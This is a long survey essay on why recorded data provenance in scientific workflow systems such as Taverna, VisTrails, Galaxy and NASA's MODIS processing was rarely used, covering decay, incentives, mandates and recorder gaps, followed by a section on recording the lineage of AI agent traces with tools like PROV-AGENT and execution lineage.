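*Discovering Scientific Workflows* surveyed researchers from 19 laboratories and analysed behaviour on myExperiment. It found that scientists, mostly Taverna users, looked for workflows by their content and context. This is better evidence of behaviour than a download count, but it concerns how people found and reused workflows. Someone can copy a workflow and run it on new data without opening the record of any earlier run.

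### Why shared workflows stopped running

Many workflows on myExperiment soon stopped working, a problem researchers called workflow decay. In *Why workflows break*, Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012) studied decay in Taverna workflows and attributed it largely to changes in the outside resources the workflows depended on.

Later descriptions of the study's results differ slightly. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (2014) reports that more than 80% of about 100 workflows, written between 2007 and 2012, failed. In *Best practices for workflow design*, Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the study, put the rate at "as much as 80%". Both figures include workflows that did not run and workflows that ran but did not give the expected results. The sample was a small part of the myExperiment collection, so the rate may not apply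 to all of it.

Hettne and colleagues listed four main causes, and a good record of an earlier run would have helped with some of them:

| Cause of failure | What a record of an earlier run could offer |
|---|---|
| Outside services changed or disappeared | The replies they had given, if the system saved them |
| Example data was missing | Inputs that had worked and the outputs they produced |
| The required software or computer setup was missing | Little, unless the recorder captured the setup |
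| The description was inadequate | The steps and values, but probably not the purpose |

The missing example data is relevant to lineage because a Taverna run produced the kind of example later users needed, with real inputs and their corresponding outputs. If people had routinely shared one complete run with each workflow, fewer users would have lacked examples. The gap suggests that many people published workflows without a record of a run, although some may have had private data or no convenient way to package the record.

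Hettne and colleagues tried to share their own Taverna workflows carefully. The workflows searched the biomedical literature for information about small genetic differences. The researchers found Taverna's export options limited and wrote that it could be difficult to relate the different outputs to each other. Lineage should have made those relationships clear, but the exported files did not show them well.

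Workflow decay may have both increased and reduced the value of lineage. Once a service has disappeared, the saved trace may be the only evidence of what the service returned, and a scientist can still use the trace to see which inputs led to a result. But the scientist cannot correct a bad input and rerun the workflow. Someone who mainly wanted to repeat or adapt an analysis might reasonably have concluded that an old trace was not worth opening.

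Systems that controlled their own components reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to *Provenance and data differencing*, the organisations that designed workflows in systems such as VisTrails, Kepler and Galaxy also controlled changes to the software those workflows used. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023) still found that 12.38% of the Galaxy workflows examined contained at least one obsolete tool, 39.09% needed tool updates before they could be reused, and 3.91% would not load. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 80% for Taverna, because a workflow that needs an update may still run in its old form.

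Grayson, Marinov and colleagues (2023) studied the problem again in newer systems in *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries*. They pointed out that the 2012 study had not analysed how failures related to a workflow's age. They tested only whether a workflow finished without crashing, which a computer can check automatically. Checking the results was harder because the outputs shared by different versions of a workflow were usually unstructured plain text. Only 25% of the workflows from nf-core, one of the two collections, had outputs that a program could compare as CSV tables. This would also make it difficult to answer another of Alper's example questions, whether several runs had produced the same output within a small margin.

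### What became of Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails

In October 2014, after almost a decade of grant-funded development led from Manchester, Taverna's original team moved the software to the Apache Software Foundation so that more programmers would share the work. New volunteers joined, and several parts of the software were released under the Apache name. However, according to eScience Lab's *Apache Taverna*, nobody obtained funding for core development, more competing systems appeared, and the original team turned its attention to making workflow systems work together. The remaining developers voted to end the project, which was retired on 20 February 2020 (Apache Software Foundation, *Taverna Project Incubation Status*).

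Alper described new features in Taverna 3, which let users save a run and review it later, as an important step towards people reading provenance. Early test versions of the new desktop program appeared in 2013, but its planned Apache release, version 3.1, never came out, so most Taverna users probably never had these features in a finished program.

VisTrails ended for a different technical reason, its dependence on Python 2. Moving to Python 3, which was incompatible, would have meant converting hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the developers stopped maintaining VisTrails instead. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) reports that maintenance stopped in May 2016 and that the code last changed in November 2017. The same survey describes Kepler as having much the same long-term weaknesses as Taverna but gives no date for its end.

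None of these explanations mentions unread provenance. Lack of interest in lineage might have made it harder to raise money, but the accounts offer no evidence of this, and even popular scientific software can lose its funding. The main public server for GenePattern, a system for analysing genetic data, had 40,000 registered users and ran 2,000 to 5,000 jobs a week. It closed on 15 November 2019 because its funding had ended, and its operators deleted the data archived there.

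A workflow system's continued use would not show that people read the lineage it recorded either. Laboratories may keep a system because it runs thousands of jobs reliably, just as some people chose VisTrails for its pictures.

Lineage can go unread because the system that recorded it was discontinued. VisTrails stored its version trees as XML, which any text editor can open, but *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* describes them as very hard to read without VisTrails. Other programs can still parse provenance from Taverna's later versions, but only if a scientist exported it in the PROV format.

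## Who paid for provenance, who benefited, and where it was used

Technical obstacles help explain why scientists made little use of recorded lineage, but many people never helped to record it at all. *Provenance Needs Incentives for Everyone* (Chapman and Rosenthal, 2011) argues that recording provenance takes time and money, and that the people who spend them are often not the people who later benefit, so they give priority to other work. Chapman's slides *Do people want provenance and are they prepared to pay for it?* (2011) include the same argument and call provenance "a global benefit with a local cost".

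### Six players in an intelligence analysis

Chapman and Rosenthal worked at MITRE, where a government sponsor had asked them to provide provenance for a military intelligence project. In their account, which uses invented names, information passed from Alice, who made observations, through several people and programs to Doug, who wrote threat assessments. Everyone agreed that provenance "would be cool", and their programme manager had told them to introduce it, but nobody would spend the resources.

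The two researchers therefore looked for something each player already wanted and could get from a provenance system:

| Player | Job | Proposed incentive | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Makes observations | Proof that others use her work | Not persuaded |
| Betty | Finds and collates information for analysts | Better search | None reported |
| Carl | Writes software that collects the data | Advertising for his skills | Adopted it, but for debugging |
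| Doug | Writes threat assessments | Automatic citations | None reported |
| Toolmaker, such as Palantir | Sells analysis software | A selling point | None reported |
| Ernie | The organisation the others work for | Easy audit records | Adopted it for after-action reports |

Ernie had to produce after-action reports assessing the process, methods and sources used. A provenance system made these easier to write, so he was willing to install and maintain one. Carl's software drew on many systems whose workings he could not see, and he liked being able to trace an error through them. He had not wanted a provenance system as such, and the researchers had not thought of offering him one for debugging.

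Betty's employer judged her on finding and distributing useful intelligence. Chapman and Rosenthal thought she might share information about her sources if she got a tool that let her search by favourite source or by how accurate a source's earlier reports had been. Doug had to cite sources in some assessments. If he entered the sources he had used into a program, it could format the citations and keep the lineage as a by-product.

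Alice's promotions depended on how often others used her observations and on the quality of the resulting reports. The researchers proposed a "Kudos Management Tool" that would show her manager which missions had retrieved her data. This seems to match her interests, but she refused. The researchers called her their "one disappointment" and did not explain why she refused. She may have done so because the tool could only help her if people further along the chain recorded their use of her data, and most of them had not agreed to.

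Ernie's service was patchy for the same reason. Without Alice's records, a lineage query might stop at the first program that handled her observation. If that observation turned out to be wrong, Ernie could not reliably find every assessment that relied on it. Three reports that all depended on Alice might also look like independent confirmations.

This is one case, reported by the people offering the service, who gave no figures for use or time saved. It fits the incentive explanation well, but Carl was also a programmer and may have found the system easier to use than the others did.

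Chapman's slides report that connecting three tools to MITRE's PLUS system took 49 hours, 4.25 hours and 1.3 hours, although these totals included work on the rest of the code. The slides also report interviews by Devan Ray Donaldson and Kathleen Fear with 17 researchers who studied proteins and used shared data. None of them considered any of the provenance information unnecessary, but they were judging it as readers, who have little reason to turn down detail that somebody else has to record.

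Provenance records can also expose whoever keeps them. *Requirements for Provenance on the Web* (Groth, Gil and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical web design company that needs provenance to defend itself against a dissatisfied customer. The full record would help prove that the company had tested the site, but sharing it might also reveal trade secrets and other customers' designs.

### Mandates and box-checking

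Governments tried to solve the problem by requiring provenance. Under the US Department of Defense's 2003 data strategy, users would be able to judge a source's authority because the "pedigree" of each data asset would be known and available. A 2007 directive said that people should be able to understand data in terms of its sources and methods, among other things. In 2010 a presidential advisory council proposed a mandatory tag, including provenance, for each unit of health data.

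Chapman and Rosenthal found that such mandates often came without funding, and that organisations had become expert in "getting the box checked" without providing anything useful. They compared the results to the document properties that many people leave blank in Microsoft Word. For example, an organisation could satisfy a rule requiring a "source" field for every file by entering "internal database" each time, which would not help anyone trace an error. They based this finding on their experience, not on an audit of how organisations complied.

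Ernie was also under an obligation. The programme manager required provenance itself, whereas Ernie had to deliver a report that needed it. The second kind of obligation may work better because a poor record makes the required task harder.

Gammack and Chapman (2015), in *Provenance Tipping Point*, describe a group they call N-Group, which had a similar duty. It had ten to twelve analysts and 50 input datasets from outside partners. If a partner withdrew, the group had to delete that partner's data and everything derived from it. N-Group had no budget for provenance, but it made more progress than the other two groups in the paper. It decided what it needed to know, made analysts enter the information by hand, and planned to use the resulting "poor provenance store" to argue for automation.

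The other groups relied on simpler methods. One, which analysed aviation data, named each file with version numbers for the data's structure, the algorithm and the upstream data. At the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, analysts kept their own notes.

### How missing recorders break a path

A single gap can make a long lineage path useless. In the brain-imaging workflow, five executions connect a scan to Atlas X Graphic. If each execution has an 80% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the chance of an unbroken path is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The picture's complete history involves eleven executions, and the chance of recording them all is 0.8<sup>11</sup>, or about 9%. If the softmean record is missing, none of the three pictures can be traced to a scan, whereas a missing record of one convert execution affects only one picture.

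Gammack and Chapman used a simulation to study how many recorders an organisation would need. They arranged 25 processes in a grid, sent data between neighbouring processes at random, and placed three kinds of recorder:

- A manual recorder depended on a person and caught 10% of events at one process.
- An application recorder caught everything at one process.
- A coordination recorder caught everything at one process and at all the processes connected to it. A message broker that many programs share would be a suitable place for one.

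By a rough calculation, eight recorders in the right places could catch everything, but an organisation may not know the right places or be able to install recorders there. In the simulation, nine coordination recorders placed at random caught about 80% on average. Getting close to that result with only six coordination recorders required adding six application recorders and six manual ones, for a total of eighteen instead of nine.

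Gammack and Chapman called provenance "good" if it was 80% complete, because they thought 100% was unrealistic. That might be enough for a general picture of how an organisation's data moves, but N-Group could not safely delete a partner's data if a fifth of the record was missing. The 10% rate for manual recording was also an assumption, based on the researchers' scepticism rather than on measurement.

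Organisations may also forget some of their own systems, which *Modelling Provenance Collection Points and their Impact on Provenance Graphs* (Gammack, Scott and Chapman) calls "grey systems". In its example, hospital staff know how a patient's record moves between the family doctor, a specialist and the laboratory in the same network, but are less likely to remember the outside specialist, that specialist's laboratory, or the physiotherapist near the patient's workplace.

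They tested the effect on layouts taken from Taverna-style workflows on myExperiment, treating each step as a separate system. In one layout, the imaginary organisation knew about five of the 13 systems. Those five formed a complete path and included well-placed recorders, so coverage was likely to be good regardless of the other eight. In another layout, the organisation knew about only eight of the 61 systems, and coverage depended much more on the recorders in the 53 forgotten ones.

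These simulations show how gaps could arise, not how common they were in real organisations. They also assumed that all recorders cost the same, but Gammack and colleagues point out that commercial software such as Palantir costs more to connect than open-source software, because outsiders cannot easily read or change its code. The toolmaker in the intelligence case therefore had more influence over how complete the graph was than its small part suggests.

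### Re-runs and failures

People did use provenance when it soon helped those who had recorded it. One such use is skipping steps that do not need to run again, as VisTrails did with its cache. Snakemake, a current workflow system, also uses records of earlier runs to decide which steps to rerun. According to I2BC's *Getting started with Snakemake*, versions before 7.8.0 compared only file modification times. Later versions also check whether the parameters, code, set of input files or software environment have changed.

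Suppose a scientist running the brain-imaging workflow changes "-m 12" to a simpler model. No input file has changed, so a system that checks only file times would rerun nothing and leave the old atlas in place. A system that also checks recorded parameters would rerun all fifteen executions. If the scientist instead replaced one scan, only nine executions would need to rerun: one each of align_warp, reslice and softmean, and all six that make the pictures.

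The scientist doesn't have to read any provenance for this to work, because Snakemake reads it. Errors in the record also have visible effects. Soon after the update *automatically rerun jobs if parameters, code, input file set, or software stack changed* added the new checks, the developers had to fix a bug that made some unchanged software environments look different. They included the fix in *propagate rerun trigger info to cluster jobs*. A similar error in a lineage record that nobody opened could have gone unnoticed for years.

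DataLad is a tool that records how files were made. In DataLad's *Previously on git worktrees…*, a researcher who used it with Snakemake said they no longer had to remember which steps needed re-running for which subjects, and asked, "seriously, how do people do it?" This is good evidence of a practical need, though it comes from one enthusiastic user. The number of executions Snakemake saves its users overall is unknown.

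Pegasus, an American system for running large workflows on many computers, used its records to investigate failures. *Executing Workflows using Pegasus WMS* (2013) explains that Pegasus started every job through a small program called kickstart, which recorded what happened and helped with debugging. Users could summarise the database of these records with supplied tools or query it in SQL. A related project, STAMPEDE, dealt with workflows of thousands to millions of tasks, where finding a failure could otherwise mean searching thousands of files. The current Pegasus manual still includes a tool for tracing failures, which can also look for failed tasks while a workflow is running.

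The tool's long life suggests that people find it useful, but there are no figures for how often they run it. Searches with it also don't always use lineage. Someone looking for failed tasks needs to know the error messages and which machines the tasks ran on, and may never have to trace a data item to its origins.

### Galaxy's histories

Galaxy shows provenance in the same interface where people run their analyses. Each analysis has a history, which lists its datasets and the tool and settings that produced each one. Users choose inputs for the next tool from this list, so they don't need to learn a separate provenance program.

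Galaxy has far more documented use than Taverna or VisTrails had. The 2026 update of *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses*, the project's own account, reports over 650,000 registered users. About 20,000 people run around two million jobs a month on the main public servers, or roughly 100 jobs each. The Galaxy Project (2025) reports more than 186 million jobs and 333 million stored datasets. The job count is presumably a running total, since that many jobs would take almost eight years at the current rate.

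These numbers show that many people work with a provenance record in front of them, but not how often anyone goes back to an old entry to find out how a result was made. A user who picks yesterday's file as today's input is treating the history as a list of files and need not care about lineage. That user still has a reason to keep the history in order, and its provenance will be there if a colleague needs it.

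### Remaking satellite data on demand

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had a more direct financial reason to use provenance. It processed observations from MODIS, an instrument on two satellites that photograph most of the Earth every day. Level 1B, the product of an early processing stage, took up a lot of space, but relatively few people wanted it. Tilmes and Fleig explain in *Provenance Tracking in an Earth Science Data Processing System* that the centre deleted these files after 30 to 60 days. If somebody later ordered one, the system used the recorded provenance to recreate it.

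The centre could store the instructions for making a file instead of the file itself, a method Tilmes (2008) called "extreme compression" in *Satellite Science Data Processing with PostgreSQL*. To recreate a file, the system needed the exact inputs, settings and version of each algorithm. The algorithms changed often, and Tilmes reports an average of one new version a day in the first year of MODIS. The next stage of processing read about 730 MB for every five minutes of observations, or around 210 GB a day, while the example record of one ozone-processing job is a short list of settings and input files.

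The centre still had to keep the raw data and the old software. According to NASA's description of the service, the raw archive was about 200 TB and growing by 3 TB a month. Most Level 1B files stayed in a temporary store that held about 400 days of observations, and the system automatically remade older ones on request. This is a documented operational use of lineage, and the organisation that recorded the provenance also saved the disk space. But the published accounts do not include the number of files people ordered this way. Tilmes expected that many old files would never be needed again. If so, much of the saving came from being able to delete them safely.

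Cheaper storage may have since weakened the incentive. NASA now lists MODIS Level 1B data from 2000 to the present as available in the cloud.

Tilmes and Fleig wrote that some data suppliers outside the centre's own system did not provide enough provenance, so the graph reached a "dead end". US export rules on satellite technology made some organisations reluctant to release details. Scientists were happy to explain their methods to colleagues but often gave low priority to recording them. Finding out where a dataset came from could still mean telephoning its author.

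NASA's *Instant Karma* describes another NASA project, which aimed to integrate Karma, the recorder from the LEAD weather project, into the production processing of data from AMSR-E, a satellite instrument that measured microwaves. Jensen, Plale and colleagues (2013), in *Provenance capture and use in a satellite data processing pipeline*, considered it impractical to modify the scientific code in the production system, so they extracted provenance from the system's log files. They used the resulting provenance graphs to compare runs and to find products that depended on a given input. They did this on a test copy of the system, so their results show that the method worked but not that operators came to rely on it.

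### Provenance as insurance

A defender of provenance could reply that how often people read it is the wrong measure of its value. Most households never claim on their fire insurance, but few consider it worthless. Similarly, a lineage record might go unread for years and then keep a laboratory from withdrawing the wrong results.

The argument can be written as a simple condition. Recording is worthwhile if:

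p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that a serious problem arises, q the chance that the record is good enough to solve it, L the loss this would prevent, and C the cost of recording. Suppose a laboratory runs a one-hour workflow 1,000 times, and recording adds 1%, or ten hours in total. There is a 50% chance that one of the scans turns out to be wrong, and lineage would then save 39 hours of searching. With a complete record, the expected saving is 19.5 hours, so recording pays even if the laboratory never reads 999 of the 1,000 records. With only a 33% chance of an unbroken path, the expected saving falls to about 6.4 hours, less than the cost. (This treats an hour of computing as equal to an hour of a person's time, which is hard on the recorder.)

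A dispute over Antarctic sea ice shows how large L can be. In the mid-2000s, scientists reported almost no trend in the extent of the ice. Later estimates showed it growing about a third as fast as Arctic ice was shrinking. Eisenman, Meier and Norris (2014), in *A spurious jump in the satellite record*, found that much of the difference came from an undocumented change in 2007 to how a widely used dataset joined measurements from two sensors. They could not tell whether the change had introduced an error or removed one. Either way, they wrote, many studies that had relied on the data needed re-examination.

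*The Importance of Data Set Provenance for Science*, an article by Denise Hills and colleagues in the earth-science magazine *Eos*, argues that clearer provenance could have prevented the misunderstanding. One co-author, Mark Parsons, had been more cautious on a mailing list the year before. In *Error discovered in Antarctic sea-ice record* (2014), he called the problem "a human error in a human correction" and noted that the dataset already contained undocumented corrections based on judgement. A workflow recorder might have logged that the file had changed, but probably not why. The case is therefore stronger evidence for documentation in general than for automatic lineage.

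It is also hard to predict which records will matter. Scott (2014), of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, explained that the centre had not required detailed provenance for its older sea-ice datasets, which were created before people considered provenance important. The data later became popular, and public scrutiny of climate research increased after "Climategate", the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails. By then, the centre could no longer record the original processing as it happened.

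Reconstructing provenance afterwards is possible but awkward. The 2014 US National Climate Assessment had 290 figures, 20 of which used NASA data. In *Tracking and Establishing Provenance of Earth Science Datasets*, Ramapriyan, Goldstein and colleagues describe tracing those 20 by hand after publication. The people who wrote the assessment were busy and often had incomplete notes, and some could take questions about provenance as criticism of their research. The team recommended giving authors instructions and templates before they started writing. The team did not report how many hours the tracing took, so the effort cannot be compared with that of recording the provenance at the time.

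A household that buys insurance receives the money if its own house burns down, but if Alice records provenance, the person who benefits might be Ernie or a stranger ten years later. The insurance argument may therefore justify a funder or an organisation paying for provenance, but it gives Alice no new reason to record it. It also doesn't explain why people would leave a record unopened when they did have a problem to solve.

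Researchers could test the argument by following laboratories with and without recorded lineage and measuring how many serious errors occurred, how long each laboratory took to find the affected results, and how many it missed. They would also have to include what every laboratory spent on recording, even where nothing went wrong. A drill would be quicker. N-Group, for example, could pretend that a partner had withdrawn and ask one analyst to find all the derived files with the provenance store and another to find them without it. If the first analyst was much faster and missed less, rare use would not be a reason to drop the store. If both ended up telephoning colleagues, the store would not be providing the protection the group was paying for.

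## Recording the lineage of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as searching the web, running code or editing files. Developers record these actions in agent traces, and they have met several of the problems that workflow developers faced. One of these, working out which inputs affected an output, has become much harder.

### What an agent trace contains

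An AI agent works in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model a text called the context, which contains the instructions, the user's request and what has happened so far. The model replies with reasoning and a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer.

The agent trace is the stored record of this loop. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the subject and lists what a trace contains, including instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, uses of long-term memory, messages between AI agents and the final answer. A common format divides the trace into timed steps called spans. Each model call and each tool call becomes one span (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026).

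A workflow run follows a plan written beforehand, but an AI agent works out its steps during the run. There may be no prospective provenance to compare with the trace, so a reader can't easily tell whether the agent skipped a step it should have taken.

An AI agent can also take different steps when given the same input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a web programming framework. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in its word choice, to zero. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged into different strategies, and only one succeeded. The trace of one agent run is therefore a poor guide to what the next run will do.

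### Fifty calls and 1,225 links

Suppose an AI agent makes 50 model calls, and each call reads the outputs of all the earlier ones. The first call reads none, the second reads one and the last reads 49, so the number of links between calls is:

0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49 = (50 × 49) / 2 = 1,225

Each link correctly records that the earlier output was in the later call's context, but this shows only that the output could have influenced the call. If the tenth output contains an error, tracing forward leads to all 40 later calls, and tracing back from the final answer leads to all 49 earlier ones. Anyone who knew only that there were 50 calls could have drawn the same graph, so its 1,225 links are no more informative than a numbered list of the calls.

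AI agents have a stronger form of the black-box problem, because every model call is a black-box step that reads everything before it. When a Taverna step took 100 names at once, the record lost detail at that step, but other steps could still have precise lineage. Taverna addressed the problem by letting a designer describe how a service's outputs depended on its inputs. This worked because the service did the same job each time, but a model call might copy a file name from one earlier output, combine figures from five, or use none of them.

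The nearest equivalent to Kepler's state reset is giving part of the job to a sub-agent with a fresh context. Suppose five sub-agents make ten calls each, and each starts with only the final output of the one before. This gives 5 × 45 = 225 links within the sub-agents and 4 × 10 = 40 from the handed-over outputs to the next sub-agent's calls, or 265 in total. But each output may depend on all ten of its sub-agent's calls, so a full trace back from the answer still reaches the first call.

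Wang and colleagues distinguish use, which the harness can log, from dependence, which somebody has to infer. One way to test for dependence is to remove an item from the context, repeat the call and see whether the output changes. Testing every link this way would take 1,225 extra calls in the example, and several times as many to separate real effects from random variation. Asking the model for its reasons takes less computation but is less reliable, because a model may cite a passage that did not affect its output.

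Security researchers face the same choice when they try to stop untrusted text from influencing an AI agent's actions. The basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) treats a response as affected by every message in the context. The paper calls this "sound but may be overly conservative", which also fairly describes Taverna's default rule.

Experiments on hiding old tool outputs suggest that many of the links carry little influence. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced all but the five most recent tool outputs with placeholders. Tool outputs had made up more than 85% of the context. On one benchmark, accuracy rose in 16 of 17 combinations of model and search method, by up to 11.7 percentage points. Keeping only five outputs would reduce the direct links from tool outputs in the 50-call example to 235.

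*The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports a similar result for programming tasks. AI agents using one large model solved 54.8% of tasks when old outputs were hidden and 53.8% when a model summarised them.

However, hiding old outputs sometimes lowered scores. One model lost 4.8 points on another of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, so some of them had probably mattered. A hidden output could also still have an indirect effect through the agent's earlier reasoning, which stayed in the context. The experiments are good evidence that 1,225 links overstate the real dependencies, but they don't show which links to remove.

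### PROV-AGENT

PROV-AGENT extends the PROV standard to record an AI agent's actions in the same provenance graph as the ordinary workflow steps around them. Renan Souza, who had earlier worked on ProvLake, developed it with colleagues at the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) point out in *PROV-AGENT* that existing tools often kept prompts and responses apart from other workflow records. In those cases, a scientist could not trace a strange simulation result back to the prompt that led to it.

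PROV-AGENT adds subtypes of PROV's agents, activities and entities. It classifies AI agents as PROV agents, tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities.

The group built the model into Flowcept, its open-source recorder, which collects messages from running programs and combines them in a database. For a tool that consults a language model, capture works as follows:

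1. When the server that provides the tools starts, Flowcept creates a record of the AI agent with an identifier and a name.
2. The programmer has added a one-line marker above the tool's code. Whenever the AI agent runs the tool, this marker makes Flowcept record the arguments and the result.
3. The tool sends its prompt through a wrapper around the model. The wrapper records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature.
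4. Flowcept links the tool execution to the model call with PROV's "was informed by" relation and attributes the response to the AI agent.

Souza and colleagues tried recording an AI agent's lineage in a design for controlling a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors beside the printer collect data on each layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one. A program scores the options, and an AI agent chooses among them using GPT-4o, a cloud-hosted model. Each choice becomes an input to the decision about the following layer.

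The live connection between the printer and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated it across the three kinds of site. They showed how five types of query would work, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision or the later layers that a faulty decision had affected. They did not report overhead, query times or any measure of accuracy. The evaluation therefore shows that one graph can connect all these records, but not how well the system performs.

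The printer is also an easier case than the 50-call example, because it repeats a fixed cycle. In the published graph, each decision links directly to only one earlier decision, so 50 layers would have 49 such links. Lineage can still become long. With five activities per layer, the decision for layer 1,000 traces back through 5,000 activities. Because PROV-AGENT treats a prompt as a single entity, the graph can't show which part of a long prompt affected the response.

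Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, used Flowcept in a larger project, a 40-day study of how plants respond to nickel. Biologists put questions to an AI agent in the cloud, while a second agent ran image analysis on the Frontier supercomputer. Flowcept recorded the decisions, conversations, model calls, generated code and supercomputer jobs. The researchers reported that Flowcept added less than 1% to the running time, but did not publish the timings behind this figure.

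All model calls in the project went through a single gateway, where Flowcept could observe them, much as every call in Taverna had to pass through its engine. This use of a gateway improves on Karma, whose records had gaps if a programmer forgot to insert a recording call.

### Using lineage to decide what to re-run

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose using lineage to control the work as well as describe it. The two researchers, from a company called ThruWire, call their method execution lineage. Somebody first divides the work into a graph of steps. Each step declares its inputs, and a model working on that step sees nothing else. The system then computes an identity for each step v:

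k<sub>v</sub> = h(σ<sub>v</sub>, x<sub>v</sub>, {k<sub>u</sub>})

Here h is a hash function, σ<sub>v</sub> is the step's specification, x<sub>v</sub> is a hash of its inputs, and the k<sub>u</sub> are the identities of the steps immediately before it. If the identity matches that of an earlier execution, the system restores the stored result; otherwise it re-runs the step and those that depend on it. In a job that retrieves sources, analyses them and writes a report, the system would re-run only the writing step if the instruction for the report changed.

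VisTrails' cache and Snakemake reuse stored results in much the same way. With a language model, restoring a stored report saves time and is also the only sure way to get the same report again. The model can write two different reports from the same inputs, and both would have the same identity because the identity does not cover the output.

Declared inputs also make the lineage more informative. If each of 50 steps may read at most two earlier outputs, there are at most 97 links, compared with 1,225 if every step can read all earlier outputs. A missing link rules out direct influence, because the model never saw that output. The remaining links still show only possible influence. However, somebody has to design the graph correctly in advance, which takes away much of an AI agent's freedom to choose its steps. Rosen and Rosen accept that open-ended exploration may work better without a predefined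 graph.

They tested the method on a memo about whether a health provider should expand its remote appointments. In one task, new material arrived about staff recruitment, which was irrelevant to the memo. In the other, somebody edited the criteria for the recommendation, adding a rule that the expansion must not increase the first year's budget. The comparison systems were two ordinary loops that received the old memo and the current sources. One of them also received a description of the change. All three systems used GPT-5.2, with three repeats per task:

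| | Loop | Loop told of the change | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant change** | | | |
| Memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant material added to memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| **Relevant change** | | | |
| Memo included the new rule | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Consistency with intermediate documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
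| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The design nearly guaranteed the result for the irrelevant change, because the graph had no path from recruitment to the memo. The loops had no such graph and had to judge relevance. Their failures are more informative, because even the loop that had information about what had changed rewrote the memo every time.

When the change was relevant, all three systems produced a memo with the new rule. Execution lineage took about twice as long as the loops, but had the advantage that its memo still agreed with the documents behind it. Rosen and Rosen also credit only their own system with preserving the earlier documents, but they give no scores for the loops on that measure. The experiments covered two tasks on one subject, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it would help.

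### Running time

Overhead percentages depend on the workload for AI agents too. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded Claude Code, a programming agent, from outside by intercepting its messages to the model and its requests to the operating system. With recording, three tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer, averaging 2.9%. The largest percentage increase was in a writing task, which went from 22.5 to 23.6 seconds. The researchers ran each task only three times with and without recording, so variation in the model's response time could account for some of that difference.

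*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) measured a far higher overhead, between 62% and 409%. Its test programs wrote many files and started many short processes. They took 0.09 to 4.1 seconds without recording, and recording added about 0.4 to 2.6 seconds. This would hardly slow an AI agent that spends two minutes waiting for a model, but it might slow one that runs thousands of quick commands.

ExecWeave's standard recorder also missed events, because it checked the computer at intervals instead of intercepting every request as PASS did. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, and when it checked every half second, it detected none. A missing entry in such a record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

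### Storage

Storage can grow much faster than the number of steps an agent takes, because some harnesses save the whole conversation again after every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each produces 2 KB of output, saving each output once requires 100 KB. Saving the full history after every step stores 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies of outputs, or about 2.5 MB.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured storage growth in eight widely used frameworks for building AI agents. In one test, an agent read a 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saves the full history at each step, used an average of 323 MB of disk space. OpenAI's Agents SDK added each message to its log only once, and its storage grew at most in proportion to the number of reads.

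Storing more data did not necessarily produce a better record. On a set of question-answering tasks, LangGraph stored 5.10 MB per task and OpenAI's framework stored 0.33 MB. Both answered every question correctly, and for both, researchers could reconstruct the conversation before each model call they checked. Some of LangGraph's extra data may serve other purposes, such as resuming an interrupted run.

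In 2008, Chapman and colleagues proposed storing repeated information in workflow provenance only once. This method also works well for agent lineage. Yu and colleagues replaced repeated text with references to a single compressed copy, which reduced storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7. All 310 files passed their restoration checks.

NASA's method of deleting a file and keeping the instructions for remaking it does not work for model outputs, because the same instructions may produce a different output. For the same reason, a hash is a poor substitute for the text. The recorder in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a hash and a short preview of each prompt, which saves space. But as with files in VisTrails, nobody can recover a lost original from its hash.

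### Names

The naming problem returns when several AI agents work together. *ClawTrace* (2026) reports that general-purpose tracing tools treat each sub-agent's work as a separate trace, and that somebody has to add labels by hand to connect them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* likewise reports that separate logs had to be joined to follow one request, and adds that passing an identifier along with each message would make this direct. Participants in the second Provenance Challenge favoured much the same solution in 2007. It should be easier to apply within one harness, which controls the messages, than between laboratories that email files to each other.

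Matching an AI agent's reported action to what the computer did is harder because the two records often share no identifier. AgentSight matches them by process ancestry, timing, and shared words such as file names. ExecWeave's optional matching tool is stricter and links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. Wong and Chen found that the tool may still link a command to the wrong process if the recorder misses the real one and a similar one remains.

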